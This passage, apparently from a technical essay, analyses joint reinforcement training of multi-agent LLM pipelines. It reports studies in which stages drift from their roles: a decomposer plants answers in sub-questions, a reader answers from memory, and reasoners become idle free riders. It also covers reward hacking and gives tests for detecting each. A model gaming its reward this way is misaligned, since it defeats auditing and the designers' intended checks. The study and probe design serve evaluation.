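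The 60.9% peak is the highest 1.7B result on math, but it came after far more training than the comparators received. Zeng and colleagues took the comparators from the model trained alone at step 290. At that step, the repaired voting run scored 52.2%, two points above the same-structure comparator and 5.6 points below the majority vote. By step 390, the model trained alone had improved from 49.9% to 53.9% with a single response, so a fair test would take its majority vote after as much training as the voting run had at its peak.

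### When several agents should need fewer samples

A division of labour might still be worth training if it reduced the amount of data required. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, derived upper bounds on the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best achievable expected reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single model with d effective trainable parameters, the bound is

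N = O( [ d log(c/ε) + log(1/δ) ] / ε² )

The O means "up to a constant factor", and c depends on the output's maximum length, the permitted range of the parameters and how strongly the policy responds to them. Halving ε roughly quadruples the bound.

For a team, Su and Wu divide the output into K segments, each written by an agent with dᵢ parameters, and treat the reward as the average of a reward for each segment. If each segment's reward depends only on that segment, the largest dᵢ replaces d. If it also depends on earlier segments, the parameters of all the agents add up, and every agent's errors can carry over into later segments. The required precision then becomes ε/K, which multiplies the bound by K². Ignoring the logarithms, the team's bound divided by the single model's is

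independent segments: (largest dᵢ) / d

dependent segments: K² · (sum of all dᵢ) / d

Suppose three agents each have a third of the single model's parameters. The team's bound is then one-third of the single model's if the segments are independent, but nine times as large if they are dependent. For the bounds to be equal in the dependent case, the three agents together could have only a ninth of the single model's parameters. If each agent instead has as many parameters as the single model, the team's bound equals the single model's with independent segments and is 27 times as large with dependent segments.

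A designer can also score dependent segments as if they were independent. Let α be the largest possible difference between this simplified reward and the true one. The bound then has (ε − 2α)² in the denominator instead of ε². With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the designer needs about 2.8 times as many samples as with an exact reward. At α = 0.05, the bound can't guarantee the desired precision, however much data the designer has. Local rewards involve the same trade-off.

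Su and Wu tested the theory on synthetic regression problems and on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 1.5B. For the independent case, they joined several GSM8K questions into one task. For the dependent case, one agent did the thinking and the next produced the solution. The team needed fewer samples to learn than the single agent in the independent case and more in the dependent case, and the difference grew with the number of agents.

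These results support the general pattern but are weak evidence about any particular program. The theory compares upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that a team needs more data. It also assumes that the reward is an average over segments, while many programs have only a right-or-wrong score for the final answer. Joining unrelated questions produces independent subtasks, but few designers would build a team for that purpose. In the running example, the second query depends on the first and the answer depends on both, so the theory gives no reason to expect joint training to save samples.

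Comparing sample counts also doesn't show which system will end up more accurate. The stages of Zeng and colleagues' generator-evaluator loop clearly depend on each other, yet that workflow gained the most from joint training. Its extra turns gave the generator more space, which the bounds don't account for.

### Which baselines to run

A developer needs several comparisons to tell whether joint training was worthwhile. The right-hand column gives the alternative explanation that each comparison tests.

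| Baseline | Other explanation for the team's score |
|---|---|
| The untrained program with well-tuned prompts | The prompts and the program's structure are enough |
| One response from a model trained alone | Reinforcement learning on one model works as well |
| A longer response from that model, or a majority vote over several | The team generates more text |
| That model in every role | The workflow helps without joint training |
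| A fixed rule in place of an evaluator or aggregator | Ordinary code can make the decision |
| Stages trained separately, then combined | Each stage improved on its own, without learning to cooperate |

Training the single model takes one additional run, after which the next three comparisons require only more evaluation. Training each stage separately takes more compute and requires a score for each stage's own output, so a developer can wait to do this until the jointly trained pipeline has beaten the other baselines.

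The comparisons should use the same problems, tools, answer format and way of counting tokens. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) applied such controls to GPT-4.1 on ten reasoning, programming and tool-use benchmarks, and at most one of the six multi-agent systems beat the matched single agent. The paper did not test joint training, but it shows that a badly matched baseline can easily make a multi-agent system look useful.

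A developer should choose the best checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another. Zeng and colleagues used the same problems for both, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Confirming a small difference also takes several training runs. With 1,412 problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error of one score is about 1.3 points, not counting variation between seeds. Reporting the last checkpoint's score as well as the best one's would reveal a decline like the one in the voting runs.

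The results from Zeng and colleagues apply most directly to small models that solve self-contained problems without tools. A team could do better with larger models, longer tasks or agents that have access to different information. In the privacy-conscious delegation program, for example, giving one model every job would defeat the purpose. The single-model baseline there should use one model for both trusted stages and keep the commercial model.

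## Testing whether stages still do their assigned jobs

Zeng and colleagues' baselines show whether joint training is worth its cost, but a program could beat all of them while one stage did another's job. The metric usually depends only on the final answer. In the notation of the first section, the program turns an input x into an output y and a trace ρ, and the probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that lead to it:

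p(y | x) = Σ_ρ p(y, ρ | x)

Many different mixtures of traces give the same sum. If the metric ignores ρ, they all have the same expected score, whether or not the stages keep to their roles. Neither more training data nor a perfect answer key changes this. A stricter check of the answers can expose a model that earns high scores for bad answers, but it can miss role drift because the final answer may be entirely correct.

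### How training can favour a shortcut

Suppose a new version of the running example starts with the two paragraphs already provided. A large model, the decomposer, reads them and splits the question into sub-questions. A small model, the solver, answers these in order. Under its role prompt, the decomposer must leave all answering to the solver.

A decomposer that does its assigned job would produce sub-questions like "Which member of Mother Love Bone died before *Apple* came out?" and "What was the earlier band of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. But it can also include the answer in a sub-question, such as "What was the name of Malfunkshun, Andrew Wood's earlier band?", so that the solver only has to copy a word.

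Take eight rollouts, four of each kind:

| Sub-questions | Rollouts | Correct answers | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Planted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The mean reward is 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would double these values. The four rollouts with planted answers (three correct, one wrong) have an average advantage of +0.25, and the four with honest sub-questions (one correct, three wrong) average −0.25. The update therefore makes planting more likely, even though the role prompt forbids it.

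More generally, let f be the share of rollouts that plant the answer, p their success rate, and h the success rate of honest rollouts. The average advantage of planting is

(1 − f)(p − h)

Whether training favours planting or honest sub-questions depends only on which works better. If the solver could answer honest sub-questions 75% of the time, p and h would be equal and training would systematically favour neither. Role drift is therefore most likely where a stage has a shortcut that works better than doing its assigned job.

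### Instructions, demonstrations and weights

An optimizer can change a stage's role through its instructions, its demonstrations or its weights.

Suppose a prompt optimizer examines a failed rollout in which the solver misunderstood "the earlier band of #1". A natural revision would tell the decomposer to name every person and band explicitly. To do that, the decomposer would have to answer the first sub-question itself, even though the instruction reads like advice on clear writing. GEPA would accept the new instruction if it raised the average score on three questions.

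Demonstrations can cause the same change without anyone rewriting the rules. Bootstrapping keeps every stage's output from a rollout that passes, so in the example above it would keep three traces with planted answers and one without. This filtering makes rare violations more common. If the decomposer plants the answer in only 14% of rollouts, with the same success rates as above, 33% of the passing traces contain a planted answer. A prompt with four demonstrations from different passing traces then has about an 80% chance of showing the decomposer at least one example of planting, just below an instruction not to do it.

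Changes to the weights can have the same effect without changing the prompt. Reinforcement learning can directly make planting more likely, as in the eight rollouts, and fine-tuning on successful traces can train the model on the same planted examples that bootstrapping would put in the prompt. Only a test of the stage's behaviour can reveal such a change.

The evidence on instructions and demonstrations is thin, consisting of individual prompts rather than measurements of role fidelity. Some of those prompts are reassuring, such as GEPA's HotpotQA prompt, which kept the query writer to its job of searching. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA copied expected outputs into its prompt, which shows how answers can enter instructions, although that experiment did not test a division of labour.

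The best measurements come from pipelines whose model weights were trained. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, introduced the term "role drift" and tested for it in two programs during reinforcement learning. They argue that prompt optimizers such as those in DSPy and TextGrad also do nothing to keep stages in their roles, but they didn't run one.

### The two programs

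One program answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA. A query writer turns the question into a search query, a fixed keyword search retrieves a passage from Wikipedia, and a reader uses the passage to answer the question. The other program answers multi-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, using a decomposer and a solver like those above.

| | Reader program | Decomposer program |
|---|---|---|
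| Models | Qwen2.5 3B for the query writer and the reader | Qwen2.5 7B for the decomposer, 0.5B for the solver |
| Role under test | Answer from the retrieved passage | Split the question without answering it |
| Starting point | Three epochs of supervised fine-tuning | The original instruction-tuned model |
| Rollouts per question | 8 | 4 |
| Test questions | 176 | 200 |
| Time per run on one A100 processor | About 2 hours | About 4 hours |

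Cao and colleagues gave each trained stage its own LoRA adapter of rank 16. They trained for ten epochs with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and computed the baseline from a group of rollouts, much as GRPO does. They rewarded only the final answer and repeated every run with three random seeds.

In both programs, the stage could earn more reward by leaving its role. The keyword search sometimes returned the wrong passage, so the reader could do better by answering from memory. The solver was so small that it often failed on abstract sub-questions, but it could copy a name. Cao and colleagues chose this weak solver to increase the pressure on the decomposer and to imitate systems in which a capable model plans for a cheaper one.

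Final accuracy rose in both programs. The decomposer program improved from about 24% to 55%. The reader program reached 44.7%, from a starting point below 38%. (This is worse than guessing on yes/no questions, presumably because the role prompt tells the reader to say so when the passages don't support an answer, and such replies count as wrong.)

### What the tests of the reader found

The main test of the reader alters the passages it uses as evidence. For example, one question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California in the original passages, but the altered version moves Mount Diablo to Nevada, so the supported answer changes from yes to no. The score is the share of questions on which the reader gives the answer supported by the altered passages.

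This score fell from 0.86 before reinforcement learning to 0.54 afterwards. The paper's results table gives 0.589 for epoch 9, and a separate comparison of training settings gives 0.75 for a reader trained on the same reward. The 0.75 figure seems to come from different runs, because that program's accuracy was also lower, at 34%. The drop could therefore be from 11 to 32 points.

The reader's starting score of 0.86 was higher than the 0.659 the original Qwen model scored with the same role prompt, so supervised fine-tuning had apparently made the reader follow passages more closely. Reinforcement learning then removed some or all of that improvement.

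Cao and colleagues compare the final score with 0.506, which they give as the score for a reader that ignores the passages. That equals 89 correct answers out of 176, which would fit a reader that always gives the more common answer. But a reader that answered from a perfect memory of the real facts would score 0, because the altered passages make every remembered answer wrong. A score near one-half could come from guessing, or from following the passage on half the questions and memory on the rest. The test shows that the passages had less influence on the answers, but not what the reader relied on instead.

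A second test, meant to settle this, gave the reader an unrelated passage. A reader that kept to its role would decline to answer. The trained reader still answered correctly 18.7% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that it was answering from memory. However, the original model scored 20.5% on this test before any training, and the paper doesn't report a score for the reader just before reinforcement learning. Guessing could also explain the result. If the reader attempted 37% of the questions and guessed yes or no, it would be right on about 19% of all questions. It would help to know how often the reader answered and how often those answers were right.

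The swap test is therefore good evidence that the reader relied less on its passages. It plausibly switched to memory instead, but that is less certain.

### What the tests of the decomposer found

Cao and colleagues measured the share of the decomposer's sub-questions that contained the "gold-answer entity", a name the solver was supposed to find. This share rose from 0.14 to 0.60, and in individual runs it grew two- to fivefold.

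Their published example includes such a sub-question. The question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located, and the decomposer's last sub-question was "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?" This clearly broke the role prompt's instructions, which required the decomposer to write #1 or #2 instead of a name found in the passages and gave a similar sub-question about Nepal as a bad example.

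But Pecos County is an intermediate answer. The solver still had to find the final answer, Crockett County, which doesn't appear in any of the sub-questions. So a rate of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the decomposer's sub-questions contained the final answer. It would be more informative to count intermediate answers, which save the solver one step, separately from final answers, which leave it nothing to solve.

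Another test removed the passages from the whole program, and accuracy fell to 5%. The decomposer was therefore mostly taking the names from its passages, not from memory. When Cao and colleagues used a training penalty to hold the decomposer to its role, 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

Zeng and colleagues' smallest evaluator similarly took over another stage's job, often solving the problem before the generator did. This alone doesn't show that training caused the takeover.

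End-to-end training can also improve the assigned behaviour, as it did for Ziems and colleagues' note-taker. Better notes improved the next search, so taking them also raised the reward. The decomposer's reward depended much less on how well it did its job, because the solver was weak.

### Gradual and abrupt drift

The reader's score declined steadily throughout the run. The decomposer changed little until epoch 4, then its rate of planted names tripled in a single epoch. A developer who tested the decomposer only at epoch 4 would have concluded that it was keeping to its role.

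A simple model gives one possible reason for the difference. Suppose a single parameter controls how often a stage takes the shortcut, and training follows the average policy gradient. The frequency f then changes at a rate proportional to

f²(1 − f)²(p − h)

The change is slow while the shortcut is rare, because few rollouts contain it. At f = 0.5 it is about four times as fast as at f = 0.14. The change is also faster when the shortcut outperforms the assigned job by a wider margin. Planting a name for a very weak solver probably helped a lot, whereas relying on memory may have been only slightly better than relying on the passages. A real model has many more parameters, so this doesn't prove that the decomposer's jump happened for that reason.

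Cao and colleagues also compared the directions of successive updates to the decomposer's adapter. The cosine similarity between updates (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5. For the reader's adapter, it fluctuated around 0.32. Cao and colleagues suggest that consistent updates precede and drive the drift, but the peak coincided with the jump, so the similarity isn't yet a useful early warning. Running the behavioural test at every checkpoint is simpler.

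### A formal definition of role drift

Cao and colleagues also give a definition that applies to any stage with a role prompt. They compare the model's predictions under this prompt with its predictions under a neutral prompt that leaves out the role. For a possible next token v after the text h, the role utility is

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

Suppose the passage says that Mount Diablo is in Nevada. If the reader answers "no" with probability 0.6 under the role prompt and 0.3 under the neutral one, the role utility of "no" is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. They define role drift as a change in this quantity during training that means the stage no longer does its assigned job, while the final score holds or rises.

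The second condition is necessary because role utility can fall even when a stage is doing its job better. If training taught the reader to follow its passages whatever the prompt, for example, both probabilities might rise to 0.9, and the role utility of "no" would fall to 0. A change in role utility is therefore a reason to examine the stage, but only a test of its behaviour can show whether it has left its role.

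Comparing prompts is also a useful check before training. With the original models, the role prompt raised the reader's score on the swap test from 0.580 to 0.659 and lowered the share of planted names from 0.210 to 0.130. The role prompts therefore had a fairly small effect. The decomposer already broke the rule in about one sub-question in eight before training.

### How far the results go

All the models came from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. A larger model might follow its role prompt more reliably, but it would also remember more facts and find shortcuts more easily, so it could be more or less likely to keep its role. Three seeds are enough to show that the decomposer's jump wasn't a single accident, but too few to estimate how often it would happen.

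The weak solver matters more, because a team with a capable solver would gain less from planting answers, and these experiments can't show how much less. Repeating them with solvers of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters would test this directly, and would be feasible at about four hours per run.

### Is a better score all that matters?

A developer might object that the decomposer program more than doubled its accuracy, and that if users want correct answers, there seems to be little reason to care which stage found them.

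Cao and colleagues reply that the roles serve purposes that the score doesn't measure. A company may add retrieval because its documents change. When a passage disagrees with the model's memory, which one to trust depends on the deployment, and a company that keeps its documents up to date will want the reader to follow the passage. On this view, the swap test measures accuracy after the facts have changed. A reader that follows 59% of altered passages will make many mistakes when prices or office-holders change, even if it scores very well on the old questions.

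This is a strong argument for the reader, but it applies less to a fixed collection of documents about settled facts, where a good memory could correct the retriever's mistakes. Cao and colleagues also didn't test the reader on real updates, which might be easier or harder to accept than an invented claim about Mount Diablo.

They argue that when the decomposer plants answers in its program, the work can't be shared among cheap solvers running in parallel, because the decomposer has already done it. The point about cost is reasonable, since if a 7B model has to read the passages and find the names, it is wasteful to pay for a second model to copy them. The point about parallel work is weaker for questions like these. Without planted answers, the sub-questions form a chain, so the solver can't look up the neighbours of #2 until it has found #2. Writing "Pecos County" in the sub-question would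 let it start at once.

Auditing is a better reason to keep the roles separate. If the sub-questions leave the answering to the solver, a person can check which county the solver found at each step. If the decomposer writes the wrong county into a sub-question, there is no earlier answer to check, and the solver will continue from the mistake. Cao and colleagues add that a shortcut learned with one solver may fail with another, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with a different solver.

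The objection holds for some programs. A developer who cares only about accuracy on a stable set of questions can accept stages that drift from their roles, though a single model might do as well at lower cost. Other developers need to test separately for the properties that justified dividing the program into stages.

### The older debate about bounded services

Before language model programs were common, researchers argued about whether optimized systems would keep to their assigned roles. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks, such as translation or engineering design, instead of one general agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services.

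Drexler argued that stronger optimization could make such services easier to contain. If a developer penalizes a translation system for using computing power, optimization should remove any ability that doesn't help it translate, much as designing a car purely for speed leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. He also argued that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource won't itself develop the capability that resource provides.

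The decomposer had such a resource in the solver, but it took over part of the solver's job anyway. This doesn't refute Drexler, because his argument depends on conditions that the experiment lacked. The solver took little compute but wasn't good at its task, and the reward didn't penalize the decomposer for doing extra work. The result does show how much his argument depends on those conditions. Giving a stage a bounded role in the system's design has no effect on training unless leaving that role lowers the reward.

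Drexler also suggested controlling what information passes between components, since a component can't pass on what it doesn't have. A designer could hide the passages from the decomposer, which could then plant answers only from memory. The 5% accuracy without passages suggests that this would rarely work, though the solver had no passages in that test either. But some questions are hard to split without seeing the passages.

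*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, came closer to predicting role drift. It distinguished two ways to train a system. Supervising outcomes means adjusting every part to improve the final result. Supervising process means training each part to do a meaningful step well, and trusting the result because the steps make sense. A process-based system for answering questions might use separate models to write search queries, select extracts and summarize them, each trained on human examples or feedback for that step.

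Ought argued that end-to-end training can nearly always improve a system made of separate parts on any one metric, but that the parts gradually become impossible to interpret in isolation. One of its examples was MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess. MuZero contains a network that looks like a model of the game, but because it is trained jointly with the program's other networks, it doesn't have to represent the game in a way that people can understand.

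Ought gave two reasons for supervising process despite this pressure. First, some tasks have no outcome to train on. The result of a policy decision, for example, may take decades to appear. Second, a capable system may find ways to raise its score that its designers would reject. But process supervision requires someone to specify good steps and collect feedback on them, and a mistake in those specifications limits the whole system.

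It also considered mixtures of the two approaches, such as Drexler's services, which have clear roles on a large scale but each train on their own results. DAC's rewards for finding evidence and for abstaining are another mixture. Ought thought that small amounts of outcome-based training in a mostly process-based system would probably be acceptable. But ten epochs were enough to change the decomposer's behaviour substantially, so a short training run may not have a small effect.

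Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that systems built from separate services would stay competitive. He noted that end-to-end learning had overtaken structured designs in computer vision and language processing, though he expected structured systems to come first because they need less computing power. The comparisons in the previous section partly support him, since one model with a longer response often did about as well as a trained team. But those comparisons used problems with clear answers, which didn't require the properties designers usually want when they split a task.

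Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a related argument against Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build "tool AI", which calculates the best action and shows it to a person but doesn't carry it out. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which recommends routes and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replied that people will prefer systems that act, because waiting for human approval is slow, and that systems able to choose their own data and computations also learn better.

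Gwern illustrated this with the same example. Google presumably tests changes to Maps on its users and keeps those that increase usage. Drivers' choices then affect traffic, which affects the next recommendations. In his view, commercial feedback has made Maps something like an agent with a hidden goal, even though its designers built it as a tool. This is also a change of role through optimization, but of a whole product instead of a prompt.

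Gwern also offered a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it can do at least as well as a tool. The same reasoning applies to stages:

best score with free roles ≥ best score with fixed roles

Requiring stages to keep their assigned roles can't raise the highest possible score on the training task, because a program without that requirement could also follow those roles. It may still raise the score that a particular run achieves, since training doesn't always find the best solution, and it may help on new questions where a shortcut fails.

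This argument is better at explaining the pressure on stages' roles than at predicting that agents will emerge. When the decomposer wrote "Pecos County", it did more of the work, but it didn't gain a new way to act or pursue a longer-term goal. Drexler himself warned that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he asked for more research on how to prevent it. Role drift in a two-stage program is a much more modest effect, but so far it is better documented.

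### Writing a test for any role

A role prompt usually describes a job in general terms, such as "answer from the passages". A test, which Cao and colleagues call a probe, must turn that description into a prediction about specific inputs and outputs.

1. Write down what the stage must use, what it must produce and what it must leave to others. The answerer in the running example must use the retrieved paragraphs.
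2. Name the easiest way to break the role while keeping the final score. The answerer could recall "Malfunkshun" from its original training.
3. Construct an input for which the role and the shortcut lead to different outputs. Replace "Malfunkshun" in the paragraph with an invented name, such as "Glass Harbor".
4. Decide in advance how to classify each possible output. "Glass Harbor" follows the evidence, "Malfunkshun" comes from memory, and a refusal or another name belongs to neither group.
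5. Run the test on the original model with the role prompt and with a neutral prompt. If the scores are the same, either the role prompt has no effect or the test can't detect it.
6. Work out what a stage would score if it ignored its input, always refused or guessed.
7. Run the same test at every checkpoint, on questions that the optimizer never uses.

The swap test is harder to pass by guessing when the answer is an invented name instead of yes or no, because a reader has about an even chance of guessing "no" but almost no chance of guessing "Glass Harbor". Counting the old answers separately also shows whether the reader is answering from memory instead of from the evidence. The developer should change every mention of the band consistently, since a reader might reasonably disregard a paragraph that contradicts itself.

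The same procedure works for other roles:

| Role | Likely shortcut | Test | Result if the stage keeps to its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer | Searches for a remembered answer | Look for the answer in the query, unless the question or an earlier passage contains it | The query doesn't contain it |
| Decomposer | Answers its own sub-questions | Look for names that appear in the passages but not in the question | The sub-questions use references such as #1 |
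| Verifier | Solves the problem again and ignores the draft | Insert an error at a known step of a correct solution | The criticism identifies that step |
| Aggregator | Writes its own answer instead of choosing one | Remove the correct answer from the candidates | It still chooses one of the candidates |
| Writer of requests to an outside model | Copies the user's private details | Count the private items in the request | The request contains none |

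Searching the sub-questions for a name is quick, but a decomposer could evade the search by writing "the band whose name sounds like *malfunction*". A more thorough test lets the decomposer keep the passages but gives its sub-questions to a solver that has none. The developer then compares the solver's accuracy with and without the sub-questions, giving it the original question alone in the second case. If the sub-questions raise accuracy substantially, they are probably revealing the answers. This test also avoids the ambiguity in the one that removed the passages from both stages.

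The test needs enough questions to detect a change that matters. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a five-point difference between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. A developer should also read some of the outputs behind the score, because an invalid swap or a name that already appears in the question can look like role drift. A stage can fail a test because it has stopped contributing, and detecting that requires a different check.

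Finally, the developer should keep at least one test out of training. If the optimizer is rewarded for avoiding certain names, a drop in their count no longer proves that the decomposer has stopped giving away answers.

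## Finding agents that have stopped contributing

An agent can also fail by doing too little. Its partner does the work, so the team's score doesn't drop and both agents earn the same reward. Researchers call the idle agent lazy, or a free rider. The decomposer that planted answers had the opposite fault, because it did part of its partner's job. A role test can easily miss an idle agent. For example, a decomposer that writes nothing gets a perfect result on a test that counts planted names.

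### ReMA's planner and reasoner

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits mathematical problem solving between two agents. A meta-thinking agent (the planner) chooses an approach and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent (the reasoner) does the detailed work.

In the single-turn version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. Each agent has its own weights, and training alternates between them, updating one while the other stays fixed. The reasoner's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a wrong answer not in that format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the reasoner's sampled solutions, minus 1 if the planner writes a formatted final answer itself.

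With Qwen2.5 7B, ReMA averaged 53.09% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.24% for the untrained model and 50.48% for a single model trained with reinforcement learning. The gain over the untrained model came entirely from two small tests. ReMA solved four more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and four more of the 40 AMC 2023 problems, but its average on the other five benchmarks was 0.7 points lower.

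In the multi-turn version, the agents share one set of weights and take turns until the planner writes a marker that ends the run. The reward is 1 only if the reasoner's last reply is correct and the planner has written the marker. The reasoner's earlier replies don't directly affect the reward, so the reasoner can leave them blank and still get the full reward.

Wan and colleagues reported several kinds of degenerate behaviour. With some limits on turns and reply length, the model filled a turn with repetitions or produced empty replies after a few turns. With another setting of these limits, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%.

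In another experiment, the planner could break up the problem, rewrite it, or leave the plan empty. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon settled on the empty plan, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to use more elaborate plans on harder problems.

In another experiment, the planner was rewarded when the reasoner's sampled answers agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. The planner then began to include the final answer in its plan, and the reasoner began to check it. One typical checking phrase became 30 times as common as under the original reward. Both agents were still working, so this role reversal was role drift rather than idleness.

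### Measuring an agent's influence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that ReMA's reasoner often contributed almost nothing. In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The word has two Es and two Ls, so the answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260. The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner gave a blank reply, the planner ended the run, and the reasoner then gave 2,520 as the final answer. In other runs, the reasoner merely summarized or copied the planner's text.

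To measure this behaviour, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to all the tokens of one agent's step, so that the model could no longer use them. They then compared its predictions for the next step with and without the block, using KL divergence. Suppose the planner's next word is "1,260" with probability 0.9 after the reasoner's reply and 0.3 when the reply is blocked. If all other words count as one alternative, the divergence is

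0.9 · log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

If blocking the reply changes the probability only from 0.90 to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.0005, so the reply had almost no influence.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500. In one condition, the prompts told the reasoner never to give a blank or trivial reply and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner.

| Agents | Reasoner's influence | Accuracy (%) |
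|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial, like the planner's | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | Much weaker than the planner's | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against trivial replies | Closer to the planner's, but weaker than before training | 75.6 |

During a longer training run, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero as the planner's grew. This is good evidence that ReMA training made the reasoner idle.

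The accuracy figures, 75.0 and 74.4, are much weaker evidence. The 0.6-point difference is three questions out of 500. Both figures also match scores that Wan and colleagues had reported for one untrained model and for single-turn ReMA, so they may not come from the multi-turn teams whose influence the experiment measured.

An agent can also have influence without being useful. A misleading reply can change the next step as much as a helpful one, and the measure doesn't cover the effect on the final answer.

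### How the training objective can favour idleness

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to how ReMA averages over turns. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the multi-turn objective for one agent is

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ωᵢₜ Âᵢ ]

Here Tᵢ is the number of turns in rollout i, and ωᵢₜ is the average probability ratio over the tokens of turn t. The other symbols have the same meaning as in mmGRPO. Dividing by Tᵢ prevents long rollouts from dominating the update, but it also gives each turn in a short rollout more weight.

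Let Z be the gradient that a turn would contribute without this division. For a short run S and a long run L that share the same beginning, the sizes of the actual contributions compare as

|g_S| / |g_L| = (T_L / T_S) · (|Z_S| / |Z_L|)

Suppose one run ends after two turns because the reasoner leaves its reply blank, while another takes four because the reasoner does some work. If both succeed with equally large Z values, the blank reply is reinforced twice as strongly as a reply in the longer run. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies did take fewer turns on average.

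Zhang and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They write that when both runs fail, the shorter one gets the smaller penalty, but under the formula it gets the larger one. Whether there is a bias towards short runs therefore depends on how likely the agents are to succeed from that point.

Let b be the average success rate on the question, and s the success rate from the current point, which we can assume is the same for short and long runs. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average push on a turn is

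(s − b) / T

If b is 0.5 and the planner has made a good start, with s = 0.8, the push is +0.15 for the two-turn run and +0.075 for the four-turn run, so training favours the blank reply. After a poor start, with s = 0.2, the values are −0.15 and −0.075, so training favours the longer run. The objective therefore encourages idleness mainly when the planner is doing well. Once the planner solves the whole problem by itself, the reasoner's intermediate replies no longer affect the reward, so training does little to make them useful again.

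### The remedy and its scores

Zhang and colleagues call their remedy Dr. MAMR, for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right". It first removes the division by the number of turns. It then adds two terms to the advantage of each step:

A_step = A_outcome + 0.1 · C + 0.1 · R

C rewards influence. For each step, the algorithm compares the probability of the next step with and without that step in the history:

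influence = log p(next step | full history) − log p(next step | history without this step)

If removing a reply lowers the probability of the next step from 0.5 to 0.1, the reply's influence is log 5, or about 1.61. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would reward idle steps, but the agents' influence rose during training, so the code presumably uses the order given here. A single continuation gives a noisy estimate that also depends on the exact wording, so the algorithm averages the influence of similar steps from different rollouts. It groups steps whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

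When agents are more active, conversations grow longer and the reasoner has more chances to build on its own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR therefore lets the reasoner write a marker that discards its previous replies and starts again. Training rewards a restart if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and penalizes it in the opposite cases. The untrained model rarely restarted, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

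The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size | One model, GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR | Gain over ReMA (points) | Gain over one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 | 5.45 | 2.37 |
| 7B | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 | 6.46 | 3.35 |
| 14B | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 | 5.25 | 4.44 |

The reasoner's influence rose steadily under Dr. MAMR, and accuracy was 5 to 6 points higher than with ReMA. But less idleness doesn't explain all of this gain. ReMA's training was unstable, and the 7B model's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps. Four of ReMA's seven 7B scores are also identical to those in Wan and colleagues' single-turn experiment, which used different training problems. Comparing Dr. MAMR with a single model avoids these problems, but that comparison doesn't adjust for the extra text that two agents write.

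Better evidence comes from removing parts of Dr. MAMR one at a time:

| 7B version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Still divides by the number of turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No reward for influence | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

The AIME differences amount to only one or two problems, but OlympiadBench has several hundred problems, and there the influence reward added 7.0 points and removing the division added 4.5. Discouraging idleness therefore probably did raise accuracy. The evidence is indirect, because the paper reports only one score for each version and not how idle the reasoner was.

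Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a process reward model, which judges intermediate steps. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attributed to reward hacking. But their formula adds this score to the probability ratio instead of the advantage. A constant added there only changes which updates the algorithm clips, so the experiment doesn't fairly test process rewards.

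### Free-riding, false parallelism and colluding verifiers

The survey by Zhang, who did not work on the lazy-agent study, lists free-riding among five recurring ways in which agent teams exploit their rewards. Two of the other four also leave a team with agents that contribute nothing.

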